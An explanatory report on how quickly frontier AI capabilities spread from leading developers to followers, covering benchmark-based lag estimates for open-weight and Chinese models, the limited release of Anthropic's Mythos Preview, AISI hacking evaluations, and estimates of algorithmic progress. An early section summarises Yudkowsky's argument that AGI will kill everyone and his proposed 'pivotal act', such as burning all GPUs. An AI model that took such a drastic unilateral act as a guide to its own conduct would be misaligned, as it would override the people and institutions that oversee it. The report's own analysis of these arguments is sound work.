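# How quickly frontier AI capabilities spread from leaders to followers, and through which channels

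## What does it mean for an AI capability to spread, and why does the speed matter?

When a company trains an AI model that can do something no earlier model could, other developers usually reach the same level later. Researchers call this the diffusion, or spread, of AI capabilities. The frontier is the highest level that any released model has reached at a given date. A leader is a developer whose models set the frontier, and a follower is one that reaches the same level later. The lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level.

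Much of the interest in that number comes from the claim that soon after one group can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work, many groups will be able to. A much-quoted version appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do it too. His reasons were that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, are everywhere, and that people keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He argued that weaker and weaker actors, with a shrinking share of the world's computing power, therefore become able to build AGI, and that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this unless hardware and software progress both stop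 worldwide. He gave no calculation for "two years" or "five", and a few points further down his list the interval is six months, a year or three years, so his claim is probably better read as "several others, soon" than as an exact forecast.

Yudkowsky argued that a group with a safe but weak AGI has solved nothing if a careless competitor catches up six months later. He concluded that the first group must use its head start for a "pivotal act", one step big enough to keep everyone else from building an unsafe AGI. His stock example is burning all the world's GPUs, which he doesn't advocate but offers as a rough measure of the power such an act would take. In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Andrew Critch rejects this conclusion but grants that if the first group lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. How long that takes matters. With twenty years,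 governments could negotiate treaties and engineers could harden the systems an AGI might attack, but with six months they could do very little of either.

### How developers make a language model, and what it costs to run

Today's frontier models are large language models. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The program processes text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word.

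Training begins with random weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and computer code. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing faulty programs. A checker scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Recent models have also learned to write a chain of thought, which is a set of working notes before the answer, and they do much better on hard problems when they use one.

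As a rule of thumb, pretraining a model that uses all its weights on every token takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. Researchers call this total the training compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the finished model takes only about 2 × N operations per token, so training GPT-3 took about as much computation as generating 900 billion tokens with it, which is not very much text for a popular service. Chain of thought increases the computation needed to run a model, because the model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning in addition to its answer.

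Deciding whether a follower has caught up also requires a common test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Any single benchmark can mislead, because the best models may all reach the top score and a developer can train for a particular test. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5. Two models with the same ECI can still differ a lot in a particular skill, so "the same level" always means the same level on some set of tests.

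### Using, holding and building

People who speak of an actor "having" a capability may mean any of three things.

The actor may be able to use a model by sending requests over the internet to machines that the developer controls, through a chat page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). The developer can watch the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. A model that outsiders can reach only in this way is called a closed model.

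The actor may instead have a copy of the model's weights. It can then run the model on its own or rented machines, copy it, and train it further for purposes the developer never approved. Nobody can reliably recall a copy once it is out. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights.

Being able to build a model of that level is more demanding, because it takes the chips, data, staff and know-how to train one from random weights. Someone with a copy has that model and whatever can be made from it, while a builder can go on to train the next one.

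Estimates for models of GPT-3's size suggest that building one costs orders of magnitude more than running one that has already been released. In July 2022 BigScience, an open research collaboration, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that anyone with 329 GB of storage could download. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy* estimates that one copy of BLOOM, running on a rented machine with eight GPUs, could write 150 million words a day for about $240. The same number of words from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would have cost about $4,000. Perhaps 5,000 people in the world had the skill to set up BLOOM themselves (90% interval 100 to 45,000), though the author later suspected that the job was easier than the estimate assumed. Building a replica of GPT-3 from scratch would have taken about $13 million of computing (interval $4 million to $36 million), enough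 to rent the eight-GPU machine for nearly 150 years.

That analysis originally estimated that even very large deployments would cost less than development, a claim withdrawn in February 2023 for the largest and most commercially successful models, because using them takes far more computing in total than developing them. So a small firm or a criminal group with a copy of a model can run it, but the copy alone does not enable them to serve millions of people.

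### One model, three speeds

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, shows how much time can separate using, holding and building a capability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

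Anthropic has chosen to let use spread slowly since then. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the company added about 150 organizations, each of which first had to meet security requirements. On 6 October 2026, half a year after the announcement, the company opened a larger programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams must still apply. Customers can also lose access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a period when Mythos 5, a successor, was unavailable to its customers. The model then returned for a set of US organizations after US government approval. A customer who held the weights could have kept using the model throughout that period.

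The ability to build a model of this kind appeared elsewhere much sooner. On 30 April, about three weeks after the announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios, in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), reported that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos had completed it. The simulated network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out, so the result does not establish that either model could break into a well-guarded company. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests. It solved one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and solved another that had defeated every earlier model. With only ten attempts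 each, the difference on the first network could be luck, so the second is better evidence that Anthropic kept some lead.

Three weeks is also too short for OpenAI to have copied anything it learned from the announcement. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI's work must have been well underway before April. Mythos Preview already existed before its announcement, since some partners had been using it for several weeks. A short lag between two developers may therefore mean only that both were working along the same lines with similar resources. Secrecy can slow the spread of a capability by stopping copying, but it can't slow a rival that is developing the same capability independently.

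As for holding the capability, Anthropic has not released the weights, and the open-weight models AISI tested in the following months were weaker. The best of them at hacking was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later placed its successor, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

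GPT-3 spread in a different order. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, and according to the dates in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. A model as good as GPT-3 with available weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and Meta gave it only to researchers who applied. GPT-3 became available for use early and Mythos late because their owners chose that timing. An owner can also decide whether to release its weights, as long as nobody steals them, but it has no control over a rival's training run.

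This affects how to count Yudkowsky's five actors. He wrote of actors able to build AGI, and builders are the ones who can keep raising the level of capability. But for the danger he had in mind, anyone who obtained a stolen or published copy would also count as a new actor, without having built anything. Users of a closed service count for less, because even a thousand firms renting one model depend on a single developer that can refuse to serve them all.

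Project Glasswing is a small test of how much a head start helps defenders. Anthropic said it began the project because, at the current rate of progress, such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to actors not committed to using them safely, and defenders should have them first. By the time the project expanded, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but each one still needs a patch that thousands of organizations have to install. Axios concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the defenders' head start was shrinking faster than expected. OpenAI also makes its own decisions about who gets access to its model, and Anthropic has no part in them.

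### Adoption, and the routes by which capabilities spread

Economists often use "diffusion" to mean the adoption of a technology by firms and households, rather than the spread of the ability to build it. How many companies use AI, and what they gain from it, depends on prices, habits, staff training and law. These figures are weak evidence of how many developers could build the model. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy* predicts that most users of advanced models will rent them, because the provider then handles installation and upkeep. A model can therefore reach millions of people even if only one developer can build it. Adoption and development are still linked, because revenue from users helps pay for the next training run.

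The ability to build a model with a given capability spreads by several routes. Chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, so reaching the same level costs less each year. Developers publish papers and code, and competitors can learn from an announcement alone that a goal is reachable. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including what failed, which is seldom published. Followers rebuild a leader's result from public information and their own experiments, or improve on it in small steps. They can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Copies of the weights spread when the owner releases them, someone with access leaks them, or an intruder or spy steals them. Sometimes two laboratories arrive at the same idea from the same earlier work, which can look like spread even though neither learned it from the other.

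## How far behind the frontier are open-weight and Chinese models?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight and Chinese models between three and ten months behind the best closed American ones, with several at six or seven. Epoch AI finds similar lags for open-weight and Chinese models because the two groups now largely overlap. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models are closed. The estimates vary because they use different tests and count the months in different ways.

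### Looking back and looking ahead

Researchers also call the lag the backward-looking gap because it counts back from the follower's present level. Anyone with a list of scores and release dates can measure it. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it depends on assumptions about chips, staff and the pace of research.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. Suppose a follower is G points behind on some scale, the leader has been gaining r points a year, and the follower gains f points a year. The backward-looking gap is then G / r years and the forward-looking gap is G / f years. If the follower is 8 points behind and gains 10 points a year, and the leader has been gaining 15, the backward-looking gap is 6.4 months and the forward-looking gap is 9.6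 months.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calculates both gaps for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Early benchmark results gave the model an ECI of about 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2). That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

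To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published a Mythos score only on its own version of the index, so scaling01 converted it to an ECI of about 161. A trend line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, with a 90% band from about nine to fourteen months. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement. The forecast is weakly supported because it relies on a converted score and assumes a linear trend. Still, a follower could be five months behind by the usual measure and need most of a year to match the leader's latest advance.

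Nearly all published lags are backward-looking, though people often want the forward-looking figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats its backward-looking result as time for defenders to prepare. AISI adds that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### From test scores to months

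The ECI rests on a method from educational testing called item response theory, which scaling01 explains at some length. Each model has one level of ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is high if a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 73% and a model at 150 should score 88%. Epoch fits every model's ability (C) and every benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (a) to all the observed scores at once, so it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Because the size of a point is arbitrary, Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130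 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The index can fit actual scores quite well. In Anthropic's version, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty of a little under 130. Claude 3 Opus's predicted score, based on its ability on the index, is slightly below 50%, and its actual score was 50.4%.

Converting scores into a lag in months requires deciding which models count as level and which dates to compare. In the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, has an ECI of 145.3, and OpenAI's o3 has 146.8. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so it's fair to call them roughly level. Qwen3 came about three months after o3's release on 16 April 2025, but seven months after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The release date shows when outsiders could use o3 and learn from it.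 The announcement date is a better guide to when OpenAI could build such a model, although the company may have kept improving o3 before releasing it.

For each day since 2023, Epoch instead takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. On 25 July 2025, o3 was 1.5 points above Qwen3, so the count runs back to the day before o3's release and again gives about three months. No Chinese model passed o3 during the rest of the period in the data, so the lag kept growing and reached eight months by mid-December.

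A daily lag therefore falls when the follower releases a better model and grows by one day each day until the next one. If a follower releases a model every six months and is four months behind at each release, its lag ranges from four to ten months and averages seven. People tend to compare models in the week of a big release, when the lag is lowest, and this alone can explain much of the difference between the five months for Kimi K3 and Epoch's longer average for China.

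### The measured lags

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind closed models since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each level of the ECI, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The average gap in score was 7 points. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By that rule DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, matched GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. At the other extreme, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a while in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

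For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). These figures seem inconsistent at first, because 8 points is more than six months of progress at 15 points a year, which is about the frontier's recent pace. The frontier rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, and scaling01's trend line for OpenAI alone rises by 14.3 points a year.

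The missing two months come from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Because every ECI score is uncertain, Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index on each one. It counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if the model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When Epoch instead required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months, which agrees well with the 8 points.

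Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6. That was clearly above GPT-5.1 but 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By the strict rule, K2.6 was five months behind. Allowing for noise, it could count as equal to Gemini 3 Pro or even a slightly later model, which would shorten the lag. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher.

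Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 until the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For open-weight models, Epoch found a lag of three months over nearly the same years. One reason for the difference is that Llama was American, so it counted only towards the open-weight figure. The one-point tolerance is also usually stricter than a test of statistical significance.

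On other indexes the lag can look much shorter. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, builds its Intelligence Index from benchmarks that it selects and weights itself. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest closed model to reach the same score on that index. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the same index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

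So the choice of index changed one model's measured lag by a factor of three or more. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models are strong in both. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general ability. The ECI seems the right choice for a report on who can build what, though a firm choosing a programming assistant might reasonably care more about the shorter lag.

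Hacking is the single skill that has been measured most carefully. By AISI's comparison with older Claude models, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long ones. The 70 short tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones for experts with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The four-month lag held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI gives less weight to its simulated networks because it has few of them and because a model may stall for lack of general persistence rather than hacking skill.

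CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 dates from October and is measured on a version of the ECI made up of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings. The same list gives a lag of about seven months for working out from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

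| Models compared | Period | Lag in months | Way of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, Epoch AI | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3.5 | Average over ECI levels; small differences ignored |
| Open-weight, Epoch AI | Jan to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the strict rule) | Average over days |
| Chinese, Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Average over days; one point of tolerance |
| GLM-5.2, yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 | Artificial Analysis index |
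| Kimi K3, scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | ECI, at announcement |
| Open-weight, hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | Closest earlier closed model |
| Open-weight, hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | ECI made up of hacking tests |

### Why the true lag is probably longer

In 2026, open-weight models lagged closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, according to one comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks. The comparison used about 110 cases in which a closed model crossed a given score and an open-weight model later crossed the same score. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several such thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. Developers can read a public benchmark's questions while putting together training data, but only the testers have the questions of a private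 benchmark.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more to the public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch AI suspects this too, and says its four-month estimate may be too short as a result. Some of the difference could also be a measurement error. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a faulty set-up there lowers the score. Some private benchmarks also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to parts of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which could have helped its closed models. Both effects may inflate the eight-to-ten-month estimate, but they would have to be large to account for the whole difference.

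Kimi K3 shows how much the selection of tests matters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, when Epoch ran it on FrontierMath. Real work may well resemble the unfamiliar tests more than the familiar ones. The large American companies can also learn what fails in practice from many more business customers, so the lag on ordinary tasks could be longer still, though nobody has measured this directly.

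Unreleased models also make the real gap larger than the ECI gap. A model needs enough public test results to get an ECI, and leading developers don't always release their best models. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The two-month figure is a personal estimate. It seems plausible given the Mythos case, but developers rarely say when a model was finished. scaling01 also suspects that K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies were holding models back over their abilities in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons.

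Whether to make this correction depends on the purpose. Release dates show when the public could first use a capability, but measuring how soon a second developer could build it requires the dates when both developers finished training, which are mostly secret.

A lag in test scores also leaves out what a model costs to run. scaling01 argues that this omission makes Chinese models look better than they should, since K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion weights, and needs more reasoning than its American rivals to reach an answer. For buyers, though, a Chinese model may still be cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. But prices include profit margins and discounts, so they are a poor guide to how much computing each model needs.

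A few biases make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to rate some of the newest open-weight models. Where testers have tried more closed models than open-weight ones, the closed models have had more chances of a lucky high score. These effects are probably smaller than the effects of public questions and unreleased models.

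### Gaps in percent

News reports often express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of about 3%, the smallest on record, down from 15% earlier in the year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, July 2026) gives the intermediate figures of 9% in May and 6% in June. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

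A percentage like this doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time, because it depends on where Epoch set the scale. Kimi K2.6 had an ECI of 151.6, 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4, and was five months behind by the strict rule. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the scores would be 51.6 and 59.4 and the gap would be 13%, but the lag would still be five months.

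On tests with a maximum score, the percentage gap also shrinks as the best models approach that maximum, even if the follower stays just as many months behind. A shrinking percentage gap is therefore weak evidence that the lag in months is shrinking. For example, if the leader gets 98% of the answers right and the follower 95%, the gap is about 3%, but the follower makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

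The choice of ranking matters too. The AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, while on the ECI every model at the frontier from 2023 until the end of 2025 was American. In late November 2026, within two months of the 3% report, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis had just changed its index, and Anthropic had released a new model, so the jump from 3% to 28% doesn't measure how far China fell behind in those weeks.

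Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. The second estimate is close to the results on the Artificial Analysis index around the middle of 2026, but shorter than any ECI estimate for that year.

### Is the lag growing?

The lag has shrunk over several years. The first model with available weights to match GPT-3 came 23 months after it, and the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 took 14 months. Since early 2025, whether the lag has grown or shrunk depends on the measure. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since then on both public and private tests. However, R1 was an unusually good release, and any trend measured from the lowest point will be upward.

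Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but this may not reflect a real increase. Epoch averaged over levels of ability the first time and over days the second, and four months is well inside the first estimate's range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In hacking, AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, though the 2025 results came from internal tests that AISI had not published and the later ones cover only two models. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months may mean that the lag has grown again, or just that the two institutes use different tests.

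The trends also differ by index. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have been improving faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, and scaling01's trend lines for the two groups cross in late 2027. On the ECI the lines never cross, and Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year, or 25 counting Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. A Chinese company can therefore keep up with OpenAI and still fall further behind the frontier if Anthropic sets it.

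The reports of a lag of up to nine months date from the last week of November 2026. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware started from that estimate and wrote that the gap would grow to about nine months if American measures against distillation held back Chinese models further. It gave no calculation for this forecast, and nobody had measured a lag that long for the newest models.

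The forecast rests mostly on reported delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but might not do so until early 2027 or later. It released GLM-5.4 instead, a smaller model built on an existing one. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expected that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it lost all access to computing abroad, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027.

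These delays make a nine-month lag plausible. If a developer starts releasing models every twelve months instead of every six, and each release is still as far behind the frontier as before, its average lag grows by three months and its maximum lag by six. Adding three months to Mozilla's range gives six to nine months. China has several strong developers that release at different times, so the national lag would grow by less than that unless they all slowed down together. It would grow by more if the delayed models were also further behind the frontier at release.

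Tom's Hardware also thought that Claude Fable 5.2 had probably widened the six-to-seven-month lag in hacking. A stronger American model does widen the gap in points and lengthen the time a follower will need to catch up. But the six-to-seven-month figure looks backward and depends only on when the frontier passed GLM-5.3's level, which a newer model can't change.

The most recent estimates are still close to the old average. ChinaTalk put China six to seven months behind in December, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk based its figure largely on Epoch's seven-month average for 2023 to 2025, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the November restrictions. A better test will be when a Chinese model first reaches an ECI of 161, the estimated level of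 Mythos Preview. scaling01's trend for the best Chinese models gave a 90% band for that date of late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are as late as the reports suggest, the second half of that band looks more likely.

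## How fast does the cost of reaching a fixed capability fall?

A developer that can't afford a leader's training run today may be able to afford to train an equally good model a few years later, because chips get cheaper and methods and data improve. The saving from better methods and data is usually called algorithmic progress.

Suppose that better methods and data divide the compute needed for a fixed capability by a every year, and that a dollar buys h times as much computation as it did the year before. A training run that first cost C₀ then costs, t years later,

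C₀ / (a × h)^t

The two factors multiply because the cost of a run is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing Epoch AI, puts h at about 1.3. With that value, the cost of a $100 million run falls to $1 million in about 3.4 years if a is 3, 2.2 years if a is 6, and 1.1 years if a is 60. All three values of a come from published estimates.

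The exact value of h matters much less. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's post for the research organisation GovAI, reports that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes h about 1.4. If a is 6, raising h from 1.3 to 1.4 shortens the 2.2 years by only a month.

Image recognition offers a check on the formula. According to Heim and Pilz, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. They report that the compute needed for this accuracy halved every nine months, so a was about 2.5. Multiplying a by an h of 1.4 and compounding over four years gives a 160-fold fall, close to the reported fall.

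The rate was lower for an easier goal. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that such results depend on the goal. Early methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so later methods save little there. Early methods might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard level, so the saving looks huge. No single rate therefore applies to all of AI, or even to all of image recognition.

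### Three estimates for language models

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied 230 models. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how badly a model guesses the next token from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error, E is the part of it that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. To allow for progress, N and D are replaced with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, so each weight or token reduces error more in a later model. Because compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates together determine how much compute a later developer saves. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a is about 2.8.

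This estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and chain of thought. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, acknowledges that this assumption is false and could be a serious flaw. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the equation can't separate the effects of compute and methods on model quality. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

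Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of prediction error. They used the method behind the ECI, on a different scale, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the capability that a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe, and only three such families had enough data, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each). The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that kept capability constant could therefore lower log(F) by 0.297 / 0.168 each year, so a is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

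The central estimate of 6 deserves little confidence by itself, because k sits in the denominator of an exponent and small errors in it have large effects. The k of 0.20 from LLaMA 2 gives a = 4, while the k of 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1 gives a = 20. Including statistical error, Ho and colleagues get a range of 1 to 50. If a is 1, only the chips get cheaper, and the cost of the $100 million run takes almost 18 years to fall to $1 million. If a is 50, it takes 1.1 years.

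The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It estimates catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the extra capability that leaders get from better methods. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them, whereas measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Catch-up may also be faster, because a follower knows that the capability is reachable and can train on text written by stronger models.

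For every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI's researcher selected the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had. Fitting a line to their compute and release dates then gave an estimate of *a* for that score. The median across scores was 16, and a weighted average was 57, which the title rounds to 60.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that its estimates are noisy. Those for single scores range from 2× to 30,000× per year. The highest is for the score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used an unusually large amount of compute for its level, not because anyone had found a tenfold saving in that week. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted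 average from 57 to about 25, so the headline figure of 60 depends heavily on that one score.

Two models from Alibaba are easier to judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on tests. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But this rate could be misleading because it comes from only two models, and both were chosen because they were efficient for their time.

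A commenter on the post argued that its method overstates catch-up because models are tuned to benchmarks and test questions leak, problems that probably also make lags look shorter on public tests. But the commenter still thought 3 was too low, and predicted that by September 2026 a score that had taken 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier could be reached with 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall. MIRI's researcher predicted a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, which makes the two predictions harder to check.

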